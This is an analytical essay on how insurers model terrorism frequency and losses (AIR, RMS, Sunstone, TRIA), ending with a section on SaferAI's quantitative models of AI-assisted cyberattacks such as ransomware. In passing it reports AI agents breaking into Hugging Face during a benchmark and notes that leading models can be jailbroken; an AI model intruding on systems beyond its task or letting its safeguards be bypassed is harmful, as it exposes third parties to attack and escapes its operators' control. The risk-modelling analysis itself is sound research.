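Three companies that already modelled hurricanes, AIR Worldwide, RMS and EQECAT, released terrorism models in 2002, according to Guy Carpenter's *Terrorism Solutions* (2014). AIR Worldwide (2002) announced its model on 3 September and described it as similar in structure to its natural catastrophe models, with attacks on a list of targets in place of storms. Each simulated attack needs an annual rate, but AIR had no record of attacks equivalent to the record of hurricane landfalls from which to estimate it.

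### Damage is the easier half

Engineers can estimate the damage a given bomb would do to a given building. *Perspectives on Terrorism Modelling* (Churney, 2006) calls the modelling of weapons' effects a mature engineering discipline. AIR worked with Weidlinger Associates, a firm with 50 years of experience in blast research. Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed RMS's model, similarly described the loss from a specific weapon at a specific target as essentially an "objective technical problem" in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005). In 2003, for example, a car bomb in Jakarta exploded short of a hotel's entrance, and blast modelling suggested that the damage would have cost one and a half times as much if the bomb had exploded at the door.

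The loss also depends on what is near the attack. AIR estimated the loss from a truck bomb at $12 billion in New York and $3 billion in Des Moines, in figures that Churney reproduces.

The models also disagree about damage. Sunstone, which the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter owns, draws rings around an explosion and applies the same percentage of damage to every building within a ring. RMS and AIR adjust for a building's height, construction and use. But the uncertainty about frequency can easily be larger. Suppose engineers estimate that an attack would cost $8 billion. If their estimate is off by 50%, so is the average annual loss. Blast testing can't show how often the attack would happen, and if it could be either once in 100 years or once in 1,000, the average annual loss could be either $80 million or $8 million.

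The models cover different types of attacks. Mitchell and Silke report that RMS and AIR concentrate on attacks that could cause very large property losses, such as vehicle bombs and aircraft crashes, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Sunstone also includes shootings and small bombs, so its attack frequencies should be far higher.

Definitions can also change within one company. Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, an early account of the RMS approach, defined a "macroterrorism" attack as one that causes over $1 billion in losses or 500 deaths. Woo's *Terrorism Insurance as Insurance Against the Failure of Counter-Terrorism* (2016) lowered the death threshold to 50 and added any attack on a highly symbolic target. The November 2015 shootings and bombings in Paris, which killed 130 people, meet the later death threshold but not the earlier one.

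### AIR's panel of experts

AIR got its frequencies from a panel of former officials of agencies such as the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Defense. It used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed at the start of the Cold War to make forecasts about subjects such as intercontinental warfare.

In a typical Delphi exercise, each expert first answers the questions alone. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts revise or defend their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers change little. Suppose five experts start with 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 2 attacks a year. The expert who said 2 realises that the others excluded plots that the police would stop, and lowers the estimate to 0.4, while the one who said 0.1 raises it to 0.2. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.3 but the median stays at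 0.2, so the result can depend on how the facilitator combines the answers.

AIR's Jack Seaquist said in *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (Insurance Journal, 2003) that the method keeps experts "on their own track" while giving them anonymous feedback. This makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate. But experts can still drift towards the group's answer simply because it is the group's, and former officials of the same few agencies may share mistaken assumptions, so agreement after several rounds is weak evidence of accuracy.

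Besides guessing an annual number, the panel divided a plot into steps for each type of terrorist group and weapon, and estimated the resources, skill, time and probability of success for each step. Modest disagreement about every step can halve the estimated chance that the whole plot succeeds. A five-step plot succeeds 33% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, but 17% of the time if each has a 70% chance.

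*New Developments in Modeling of Catastrophic Events* (Seaquist, 2002) shows how AIR turned the panel's judgements into an attack rate for each building. The experts estimate how often each group attacks and how it divides its attacks among target types, weapon types and places. The model then spreads each share over the individual buildings of that type, giving more to "trophy" targets with symbolic value.

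Suppose a group carries out 0.5 attacks a year, and 4% of them are car bombings of office buildings in one city. The city then has 0.02 such bombings a year. If it has 50 office buildings, and one is a trophy target ten times as attractive as each of the others, that building's rate is 0.02 × 10/59 a year, or about once in 300 years. The rate for each of the others is about once in 3,000 years.

In AIR's newsletter, Chia (2016) reports that the company assembled about 300,000 potential US targets and used 41,000 of them, including about 100 trophy targets, in its event set. The set covers 500,000 simulated years, all of which depend on the panel's estimates.

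### RMS's count of foiled plots

RMS separates the overall rate of successful attacks from their distribution among scenarios. It calculates that distribution by combining the relative likelihoods of each weapon, city and type of target. A weapon's likelihood depends on how often terrorists have used it, how difficult it is to use and how often the authorities intercept attacks that use it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where data are scarce, RMS works through a tree of the conditions an attack would require. It gives more weight to larger and economically more important cities, and to cities that terrorists are known to have considered attacking.

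If a weapon accounts for 10% of successful attacks, a city for 40% and a target type for 20%, multiplying these shares gives that combination 0.8% of the total. At an overall rate of 0.15 attacks a year, it would occur about once in 830 years.

RMS estimates the overall rate from court records. Its *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* counts 30 major US plots that led to convictions in the decade after 11 September 2001. RMS adds the occasional plot that escaped detection. It names three major plotters whom the authorities failed to stop in the United States before the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Two tried to blow up airliners and one left a car bomb in Times Square, but all three bombs failed.

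Three undetected plots in ten years is 0.3 a year. If half of such bombs worked, there would be roughly 0.15 successful attacks a year, or one every seven years. But with only three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from one successful attack in about 2 years to one in 32, even if the assumption about bombs is exactly right. That is a 14-fold range, the same as for Florida's three category 5 landfalls.

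Convictions are also an imperfect count of plots. They omit plots that the plotters abandoned or the authorities disrupted without a trial, and they include some that might never have become attacks. Woo explains that undercover agents are especially effective against lone extremists who lack the expertise and resources to attack without the agent's help. Such a conviction shows that the person was willing to attack, but not that they could have done so alone.

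### The more plotters, the likelier the arrest

RMS also estimates the chance that the authorities will foil a plot of a given size. Woo reasons that a plot escapes surveillance only if every member avoids communications that would give it away, so the probability of escape is the product of the members' individual probabilities. Woo's figures, for US and British surveillance, include these:

| Number of plotters | Chance of being foiled | Chance of escaping |
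|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 74% |
| 2 | 46% | 54% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 78% | 22% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |

Tip-offs and informants further raise the chance that a plot is foiled. As evidence, Woo cites an instruction from Osama bin Laden that a large operation against the United States should involve no more than ten people.

The full table has ten entries, but all of them match one formula to within about a percentage point:

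chance of being foiled = 1 − 0.74ⁿ

where n is the number of plotters. Nearly everything therefore depends on the 26% for a single plotter. If that figure were really 20%, a lone attacker's chance of escape would rise only from 74% to 80%, but a ten-person plot's would more than double, from 5% to 11%. The estimated frequency of the largest attacks, which insurers fear most, is the most sensitive to an error in this one number.

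The formula also treats each plotter as a separate risk of exposure. Woo points out that relatives need to communicate less. Brothers carried out the Boston bombing and the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, and a married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting. Larger groups can also limit their exposure by keeping members in separate cells. For the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001, the formula would give a 0.3% chance of escape. This is not a fair test of the formula, because surveillance was weaker then, but a model that relies on it will assign such attacks an extremely low frequency.

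### Sunstone's weighted history

Sunstone starts from the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of past attacks. It divides the world into eight zones and gives each past attack a weight that depends on its age:

| Age of attack | Weight |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 65% |
| 5 to 10 years | 25% |
| 10 to 25 years | 8% |
| Over 25 years | 2% |

Mitchell and Silke give the example of a zone with two small bombings of police stations, one in 2018 and one in 1990. While the 2018 bombing is recent, it adds 0.65 to the zone's raw frequency, and the 1990 bombing, by then over 25 years old, adds 0.02, which gives 0.67. To get from this figure to attacks per year, the model converts it into a share of all attacks in the zone, and bases the zone's total on the number of attacks in the year before the new version's release.

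Suppose the raw frequencies of all combinations of weapon and target in the zone add up to 67, and the zone has 300 attacks a year. Small bombings of police stations then make up 1% of attacks, or three a year. Experts can move this figure up or down by at most 20%, so the final rate would be between 2.4 and 3.6 a year. The model divides this rate among the police stations on its list, giving different weights to more and less important ones.

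The age bands can make the raw frequency change suddenly. When the 2018 bombing passes its fifth anniversary, the frequency drops from 0.67 to 0.27, although the threat to police stations may be the same as the day before. An expert who thinks the drop is unjustified can raise the figure by only 20%, to 0.32. A type of attack that has never happened in a zone has a raw frequency of zero, which stays at zero after a 20% increase. Sunstone does model nuclear attacks, so their rates presumably come from another source.

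Sunstone also does not adjust its numbers for changes in how many plots the authorities foil. If the police in one country go from stopping 80% of plots to 90%, the number of successful attacks halves, but a record dominated by the previous five years will take time to reflect this. Within a zone, the only difference the model includes between a dangerous area and a safe one is the number of listed targets in each.

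Mitchell and Silke call the approach to probabilities "simplistic and somewhat arbitrary", which is notable because Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter. They also criticise all three models for depending on qualitative judgement. AIR's panel estimates the steps of a plot, RMS ranks cities and targets, and Sunstone's developers choose the weights.

### Terrorism as a control process

Woo argues that terrorism is a control process, in which counter-terrorism limits how often major attacks can succeed. An attack usually brings more police, tighter borders and new laws, which make another attack less likely. The Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent, so it would overstate the chance of several major attacks in one year. Hurricanes don't make later hurricanes less likely, and four struck Florida in 2004, but Woo sees only an extremely small chance of three or more major terrorist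 attacks at separate times in a year.

Woo illustrates the argument with a model that has two states. While security is relaxed, major attacks succeed at a rate U. Each success makes security strict, and no attack succeeds until it relaxes again, which happens at a rate V. The long-run frequency is:

successful attacks per year = U × V / (U + V)

If relaxed security lasts two years on average before an attack succeeds (U = 0.5), and strict security then lasts four years (V = 0.25), an attack succeeds every six years. Doubling U to 1 shortens this cycle only to five years. However strong the terrorists become, the frequency can't exceed V, or one attack every four years. If the government instead keeps security strict for eight years, with U still at 0.5, the six-year cycle lengthens to ten years.

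That limit follows from the assumption that no attack succeeds while security is strict. Woo presents the model as a teaching illustration, and real security is never perfect. The argument also depends on a capable government. RMS says where counter-terrorism forces are weak or corrupt, terrorists can attack more or less at will, and the risk can't be modelled except for a few heavily guarded properties.

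Even a tight limit on the number of attacks leaves their cost very uncertain. In RMS's model, the standard deviation of annual losses is almost six times the average.

### Attacks that move to weaker targets

Woo's other main principle is that terrorists follow the path of least resistance. After two US embassies were bombed in 1998, the US government strengthened scores of others. In November 2003, attackers bombed the British consulate in Istanbul and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC. Woo reports that terrorists had also scouted the American mission there, but that its security was too strong for them to form a plan. RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) similarly notes that the London bombers of 2005 chose public transport, which had minimal security, over a well-defended government building.

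RMS's model represents this behaviour with game theory, the mathematics of conflict between decision-makers. The formula in Woo's early paper gives the most attractive targets the highest probability of attack, but shifts some probability to less attractive targets because the most attractive ones are likely to be the best defended.

The effect on total risk can be large. Suppose terrorists attempt an attack once in ten years on one of three buildings. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and a success costs $1 billion. They choose building A 60% of the time, and B and C 20% each. The owner of A then installs barriers that halve the chance of success there to 25%. If the terrorists notice, they might choose A only 20% of the time, and B and C 40% each. The table shows the average annual loss:

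| Building | Before | After, if targets stay the same | After, if attackers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| B | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| C | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | $50 million | $35 million | $45 million |

The expected loss at A falls by 83%, so its owner deserves a much lower premium. The expected losses at B and C double, although nothing about those buildings has changed. An insurer that covers all three saves 10%, not the 30% it would calculate from the engineering alone. If the terrorists stopped targeting A altogether, the total would stay at $50 million. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes targets as working at cross-purposes when each tries to deflect an attack.

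If B and C were worth half as much as A, the total after the switch would be lower, at $25 million. Switching can also reduce insured losses without saving any lives. Woo, for example, expected better security at commercial buildings to push attacks towards public transport.

Foiling plots before the terrorists reach any target protects all three buildings at once, so it doesn't move risk from A to its neighbours. IIASA's *Modeling terrorism* (2014) describes a separate model by Edward Kaplan, who used court records to estimate how long plots last and how many are in progress. In that model, doubling the number of FBI agents raises the share of plots detected from 80% to 89%. The share that escapes detection falls from 20% to 11%, which would cut the original $50 million to about $28 million. Each further increase in agents helps less, and detection never reaches 100%.

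## How well terrorism models have been tested

In a white paper on whether Congress should renew the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, RMS says it has checked its estimate of how often terrorist attacks succeed in the United States against real plots from the decade after 11 September 2001. RMS allowed for the chance that the authorities would foil each plot and the chance that the weapon would fail. It reports that the resulting frequency, after allowing for near misses, "aligns closely" with the frequency in its model, but the paper gives neither number.

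### Near misses as evidence

Successful attacks are so rare that it makes sense to count near misses. A plot that had a 20% chance of succeeding counts as a fifth of an attack, so 30 such plots count as six attacks even if all of them failed. This is difficult because someone has to estimate each plot's chance of success.

The next table applies Woo's detection figures to the 30 plots in RMS's count. It assumes that half of all weapons work and that every plot had the same number of members.

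| Plotters in each plot | Chance of escaping detection | Expected successes in ten years | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 22% | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The answer varies tenfold depending on the size of the plots, and RMS doesn't list the sizes. Without them and the two frequencies, a reader can't tell how demanding the comparison was.

RMS also seems to have used the same plots to build the model and to check it. It bases the modelled frequency on convictions and undetected plots, and the check uses plots from the same decade and the same principle that larger groups are easier to catch. If RMS had set every plot's chance of escape at twice its true value, both frequencies would double and still agree. A stronger test would set the frequency using only plots up to 2011 and compare it with what happened from 2012 onward.

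RMS released its first model in 2002, before most of these plots, so the original frequencies can't have come from them. But the company updated the model every year, according to Ulrich's testimony to Congress on behalf of RMS (*Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market*, 2006). The white paper doesn't say which year's frequency it checked.

RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005) made one early forecast public. RMS's standard outlook for 2004 gave a 33% chance of at least one al-Qaeda attack within the year and an 18% chance of at least one attack by another foreign group. If the 33% had applied every year from 2004 to 2012, the chance of no al-Qaeda attack in those nine years would have been 2.7%. By RMS's own account, no major plot in the United States succeeded in that time.

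The forecast may have been better than this record suggests, because RMS offered the figure for a single year and the threat may have fallen afterwards. The assessment also depends on what RMS counted as an attack, which RAND's summary doesn't specify. Two major plotters got past the authorities in those nine years, one in 2009 and one in 2010, but their bombs failed. If the 33% included failed bombings, it implied about three years with an attack, and two would not be unusual.

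### What "almost six times" measures

RMS measures uncertainty by the spread of annual losses in its model. The standard deviation of those losses is almost six times the mean. If attacks were independent and all cost the same, a ratio of six would mean one attack every 36 years on average.

A ratio that high makes the average annual loss almost impossible to check against claims. The average of 25 years of real losses would have a standard error of 120% of the true mean, and getting it down to 20% would take 900 years of data.

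The ratio also doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. It measures how much losses would vary from year to year if every frequency in the model were correct, so an insurer can't tell from it whether the true frequencies are half as high.

Ulrich's testimony conflates variation in the number of events with uncertainty about their underlying rate. Ulrich argued that the frequency of successful attacks is less uncertain than the frequency of hurricane landfalls, because the security services would never let fifty major plots develop in a year, while fifty tropical storms are possible. This is a fair point about variation, but the underlying rate is much less certain for attacks than for landfalls. The 113 landfalls in Clark's 86-year record fix the average to within about 20%, whereas RMS's three undetected plots leave a 14-fold range.

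### Three models of different things

If the models can't be checked against losses, an insurer might at least check them against each other. Mitchell and Silke show how little the three have in common:

| | RMS | AIR | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 7,000 | About 300,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Countries where it gives probabilities | 7 | 1 | 241 |
| Bombs | 272 to 10,000 kg | 226 to 23,000 kg | Under 25 to 10,000 kg |
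| Shootings | No | No | Yes |
| Largest nuclear device | 5 kilotons | 50 kilotons | 10 kilotons |

Mitchell and Silke find it hard to justify the chosen sizes of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. RMS's largest anthrax release, for example, is 75 kg and AIR's is 1 kg.

Two models could therefore produce very different losses for the same insurer even if both were right about the attacks they cover. They could also produce similar losses by chance, if one had more attacks and the other had costlier ones. Mitchell and Silke suggest that future work run all three models on one standard portfolio and compare the results with real losses. They based their descriptions of the models on the vendors' technical documents, and Mitchell's employer owns one of the three.

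They suggest that insurers have not demanded better models partly because there have been so few large losses since 2001.

### The plots that nobody counts

All three models draw on records of past attacks, and Mitchell and Silke point out that these records mostly contain attacks that succeeded to some degree. Experts can guess how many plots the authorities stopped, but they can't know the number or compare countries without security clearance in each one.

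The effect of secret plots on an estimate depends on how the analyst uses the record of plots. Suppose the public record contains 30 plots, three of which escaped detection, and the authorities then reveal that they secretly stopped another 30. An analyst who multiplies the number of plots by a fixed chance of escape would double the estimated frequency. An analyst who calculates the chance of escape from the record would lower it from 10% to 5%, leaving the estimated frequency unchanged. RMS's method contains elements of both approaches, so it isn't obvious how secret plots would affect its estimate.

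Ulrich said that information about unpublished foiled plots was among the data that would most help RMS, along with how far each plot had got and how sure the authorities were about it. Totals would have been enough, without operational details. AI developers could also publish totals of blocked attacks without operational details.

AIR's experts used some evidence on foiled plots. In 2011, according to Claims Journal, AIR lowered the frequency and severity of attacks in its US model. Its experts judged that al-Qaeda and its allies had become less capable of large coordinated attacks, and they considered a New York State study of 32 plots since 2001. Many of these plots are presumably among the 30 that RMS counted, so agreement between the two companies would be weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

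Five years later AIR raised the frequency again. Chia (2016) links the general threat to the rise of Islamic State and shows counts of US attacks up to 2014 that used weapons like those in the model. The model still excluded shootings, so the Orlando massacre in June 2016 would not have counted as a modelled event.

Both changes may have been right, since a model has to be updated when the threat changes. But neither account gives the size of the adjustment or compares the old frequency with what had happened since the previous version. Such revisions keep a model close to recent history, which also makes it hard to show that the model was wrong.

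### What outsiders concluded

GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that insurers and brokers had little confidence in the models' estimates of frequency but found them useful for estimating what a particular attack in a particular place would cost insurers. GAO spoke to a limited number of large insurers, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and did not assess the models itself. GAO also found that some federal agencies struggled to judge the relative likelihood of different attacks, even with classified data.

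RAND used RMS's model to work out how to divide federal security grants among 47 urban areas according to their share of the risk. The absolute frequency of attacks matters less for this purpose. RAND said the threat was probably the greatest source of uncertainty, ahead of a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and that estimates of it "must be treated with suspicion".

RAND therefore tested how far off the shares could be if each city's true risk differed from RMS's estimate. When the risks could be up to ten times higher or lower than estimated, New York's share of the total ranged from 2.8% to 96.1% over 5,000 simulations. RAND also ran cases with errors of up to a factor of 100. It assumed these factors to stress the estimates, and nobody had measured RMS's actual error. RMS was a partner in the RAND centre that published the work.

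In RAND's comparison, a much simpler measure, population multiplied by population density, came fairly close to the RMS-based estimate. But that measure can't be used to predict how a new weapon or defence would change the risk, which is the main reason to build a detailed model.

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, was harsher about the government's own models. Its 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, objected to assigning fixed probabilities to the choices of intelligent adversaries, who adapt to defences. It advised the department not to use the assessment as it stood. The council's broader 2010 review found that none of the department's risk analysis methods, except those for natural disasters, was yet adequate to support its decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested. Neither review examined the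 insurance models, though RMS also uses a tree of estimated probabilities to model chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

Gerald Brown and Tony Cox took the objection further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Attackers may act on information that the analyst doesn't have and that the analyst's probabilities therefore don't reflect. Suppose there are two buildings, and an attack would succeed 90% of the time at the one with a broken alarm and 10% of the time at the other. An analyst who can't tell which building the attackers will choose gives each a 50% chance and calculates that the attack will succeed half the time. But attackers who have scouted both buildings will choose the one with the broken alarm and succeed 90% of the time.

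More expert opinion wouldn't fix this if the experts haven't seen the alarm either. An average attack success rate for an AI model can mislead in the same way, because a real attacker who knows which attack works has no reason to try the others.

RMS has answered several of these criticisms. It says it models terrorists' strategy, which is to cause as much loss as security allows, and leaves their tactics to the police. It calls this assumption conservative because terrorists who chose badly would cause less damage. But that reasoning doesn't cover attackers who know of a weakness that the model leaves out.

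RMS answers the complaint that it has no classified information by saying that such information is essential for stopping a particular attack but not needed for estimating likelihood. About seven years earlier, Ulrich had told Congress that several kinds of classified information would improve the estimates. The two positions are compatible, since a model can be usable without the data and better with them, but Ulrich was more candid about what is missing.

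### Selling insurance without trusting the frequency

Insurers kept selling terrorism cover by relying on limits they could set without estimating how often attacks happen. Ulrich's examples are a cap of $500 million on an insurer's exposure within any circle of 400 metres' radius, across all types of policy, and a cap of $100 million on its loss from a two-ton bomb anywhere in the country. Under the first cap, an insurer that already covers $450 million in one circle would turn down an $80 million building there, whatever the odds of an attack.

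These limits control the insurer's worst loss, so it can survive an attack even if it got the price badly wrong. They are little help in setting the right premium, which depends on how often attacks happen.

Even the caps depend on how an insurer draws the circles. Mitchell and Silke show that RMS's tool places circles on a grid without overlap, so valuable buildings near each other can fall in the gaps between circles. AIR's software instead searches for the circle that contains the most insured value.

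Insurers use exclusions for losses too large for any cap. RMS reports that terrorism policies almost always exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Using its model, RMS estimated that a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Chicago would cause a loss of $530 billion, when the US insurance industry had a total surplus of about $600 billion. But GAO found that many states limit what insurers can exclude from workplace injury cover, and that courts might not uphold some exclusions in property policies.

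The federal government bears much of the remaining risk. After the 2001 attacks, most state regulators let insurers exclude terrorism. The lack of cover threatened to halt lending and construction, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and commits the government to sharing their losses.

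Naamane (2025) sets out the current terms in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*. The government pays only if the Treasury certifies the attack and insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government pays 80% of the rest, until the industry's total losses reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all.

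Except after the largest attacks, the Treasury must recover money through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. Policyholders therefore pay part of the cost once the amount is known, and nobody has to forecast it.

The law would be poorly suited to harm caused by AI. It can cover losses under some cyber policies, but Naamane notes that an attack must be violent or dangerous, aim to coerce the population or influence the government, and generally cause its damage in the United States. The agents that broke into Hugging Face while working on a benchmark weren't trying to coerce anyone.

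### Twenty-four years without a certified attack

The Treasury has never certified an attack under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The act expires at the end of 2027. The House passed an extension in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*), and the Senate passed its own version on 28 September. Both would add seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). On 7 December, Newsroom America listed a terrorism insurance bill among that week's House votes.

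A record of zero certified attacks doesn't mean zero terrorism. It includes the year of the Boston Marathon bombing. RMS reports that critics of the backstop nonetheless cite the years without a payout as a reason to end it. RMS itself describes successful large-scale attacks as events that may occur once in a generation or less. If they are independent, the chance of seeing none in the 24 years since the act became law is:

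| True rate | Chance of none in 24 years |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 9% |
| Once in 30 years | 45% |
| Once in 100 years | 79% |
| Once in 300 years | 92% |

The years without an attack are evidence against a rate of once in a decade, though they don't rule out even that rate at 95% confidence. They barely distinguish between the other three rates. They favour once in 100 years over once in 30 by less than two to one, while an insurer's average annual loss would be more than three times as high at once in 30 years as at once in 100. It would take about 128 years without an attack, with the rate unchanged throughout, to favour once in 100 years by 20 to one.

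## Scenario models of AI misuse

Terrorism modellers can at least consult a record of past plots. Nobody has a record of crimes committed with AI models that don't exist yet, so estimates of their cost have to start from scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how the research organisation SaferAI builds such scenarios and puts numbers on them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model covers one kind:

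expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of completing every step × damage per successful attack

The first two factors give the number of attempts per year, which red teaming can't measure. SaferAI uses scores on benchmarks of hacking skill, which measure what a model could do for a criminal with full access to it. An attack success rate would add one more factor, the probability that the criminal gets past the model's safeguards. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues leave this factor out, in effect setting it at 100%, because determined people can still jailbreak leading models. The 100% figure is more plausible if a criminal can keep trying until a jailbreak works, but they may need the model's help more than once.

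### Ransomware without AI

The method has six steps, and the first three produce a baseline for a world in which AI gives criminals no useful help. The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack can give hundreds of them, so the modellers kept those that had been common in the past, were realistic and seemed likely to change with AI. The nine scenarios in the cyber study range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that disrupts a power grid or spies on a weapons maker. Crime groups that steal data, block online services or hold companies to ransom fall in between.

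In the second step, the modellers break each attack into the stages at which it could fail. In the third, they estimate every factor from crime statistics, past cases and a reviewer's advice. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they assume ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has to get through nine stages, with success probabilities from 50% to 90%, so its overall chance of success is 6.4%. A completed attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for the victim's recovery, so the expected damage is about $100 million a year.

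Several of these inputs are very rough, and the modellers mark some of them with the warning "source material is weak". They arrived at ten groups by starting with an assumed 700 and guessing how many are large enough, choose targets of this size and attack in this way. They chose 200 attempts as a compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, they would have been about 550 and 625.

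### From a benchmark score to a probability

The fourth step is to choose benchmarks that could indicate how much a model would help at each stage. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is built from real software flaws. In the fifth step, experts turn scores into probabilities. They consider one benchmark task at a time and estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group is to complete the stage if that task is the hardest its model can reliably solve. Repeating this for harder tasks gives a curve that links scores to probabilities.

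SaferAI had tried this on a single stage in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how likely a crime group attacking a large company was to develop and deploy malicious software. The study used five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. Professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%. The specialists put it at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

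If nothing else changed, the second range would mean 1.6 to 2.6 times as many successful attacks. Help with this stage alone could at most quadruple the number, because the probability of success at this stage can't exceed 100%.

Murray and colleagues report a "large divergence in opinion between experts", and their sample was small. They invited twenty experts, seven of whom answered every question in a two-hour online workshop that allowed 15 minutes per task. They discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question, which may have left only five complete sets.

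Real models also don't neatly fit the question's assumption that a model solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of in 2025 was five solved tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the modellers treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

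### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 specialists for the cyber study, and nine agreed to take part. They used a variant of the Delphi method, with a discussion between two rounds of estimates, and worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. Even this one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

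Doing the same for all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human specialist to look for implausible answers. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage, and the difference could exceed a factor of ten. The estimates for the other eight scenarios come only from the simulated experts.

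The human experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, with the rest in between. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, and that expert may have overlooked the baseline.

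In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI models of autumn 2025 than without AI. It rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs. It fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by a leading state, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

Part of the fall comes from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anything from 0 to 60. The study's formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, gives 16.7. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10, and the number of attackers appears to fall by 40%.

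### Small changes at every stage

If each stage of a five-stage attack succeeds 50% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. If the true rate for each stage is 60%, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, or two and a half times as often. Over nine stages, the same error would make the estimate too low by a factor of five.

The simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against smaller companies show this compounding. The next table multiplies the most likely value of each factor, as SaferAI did for the baseline. The last column is for models that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected from both benchmarks.

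| | Without AI | Models of autumn 2025 | Models that solve the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of completing all nine stages | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $260 million | $590 million |

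With the 2025 models, no stage's probability rises by more than about 11 percentage points, but the probability of completing all nine stages rises by 70%. Modest increases in the other factors then bring the damage to two and a half times the baseline. This is a rough calculation, and the study itself compares averages from a simulation.

Multiplying the success probabilities for each stage is correct only if each probability is conditional on having completed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each stage 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50%, and multiplying it across five stages gives 3.1%. The true figure is 29.5%, because the attackers who get past the first stage are mostly skilled and usually get past the later stages too.

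Murray and colleagues ask their experts for conditional probabilities. But some of the baseline evidence, such as the share of companies that use a certain kind of security monitoring, describes companies in general. Companies that criminals have already broken into probably have weaker defences than most, so the baseline may be too low.

Errors in the estimates can also be correlated. Suppose an analyst thinks each of five stages has either a 40% or a 60% chance of success, and considers the two equally likely. If the stages are unrelated, the average chance that an attack succeeds at all five is 3.1%, and there is a 1 in 32 chance that every stage is at 60%, which would give a success rate of 7.8%. If one unknown, such as the general quality of companies' defences, determines all five, the average rises to 4.4%, and the chance of a 7.8% success rate rises to 1 in 2.

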